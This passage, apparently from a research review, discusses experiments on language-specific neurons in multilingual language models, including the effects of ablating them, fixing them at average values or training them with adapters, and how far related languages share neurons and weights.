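Mondal and colleagues write that zeroing doesn't lower performance significantly. That fits their other task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, where no score fell by more than 1.6 points, but not the middle column of this table. The models relied on the low-entropy neurons to answer questions in those languages, while the neurons from the second method were mostly dispensable.

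A model can depend on a neuron without performing better when that neuron is more active. Holding the low-entropy neurons at their average values for the test language changed question-answering scores by between −46 and +3 points. On the sentence task, the same intervention raised Llama's score by at most 0.4 points. A neuron that responds mainly to Chinese may still have to respond differently to different Chinese sentences, and fixing its value removes those differences.

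Training these neurons didn't help either. With adapters on the neurons for English, for the test language or for both, Llama's scores on the sentence task stayed within half a point of the original, and adapters on random neurons gave similar results. But the team also trained the attention layers in every run, so all the learning could have happened there, whichever neurons were trainable. The results are therefore weak evidence about what the neurons could learn, and training them alone would be a fairer test. The experiment does show that choosing neurons by language brought no advantage in an ordinary training set-up.

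Language-specific neurons may also be only part of how a model handles several languages. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) identifies two types of neurons that move a model's internal vectors between regions for particular languages and a region that languages share. Most neurons of the first type were language-specific, but a search for language-specific neurons would miss many of the second type because most of them were not.

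The methods give conflicting results on whether related languages use the same parts. Zeroing the weights for Russian also hurt Ukrainian, and damage to the English and French weights had overlapping effects on the brain predictions. But according to *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025), earlier research on the model BLOOM found that similar languages don't necessarily share many neurons. These results come from different models and different measures. Two languages can activate different neurons and still depend on many of the same weights, especially in attention, which neuron counts leave out. To test how much of the conflict comes from the methods, researchers could choose weights and neurons in a single model, then damage and freeze each set and compare the effects with those of random sets of the same size.
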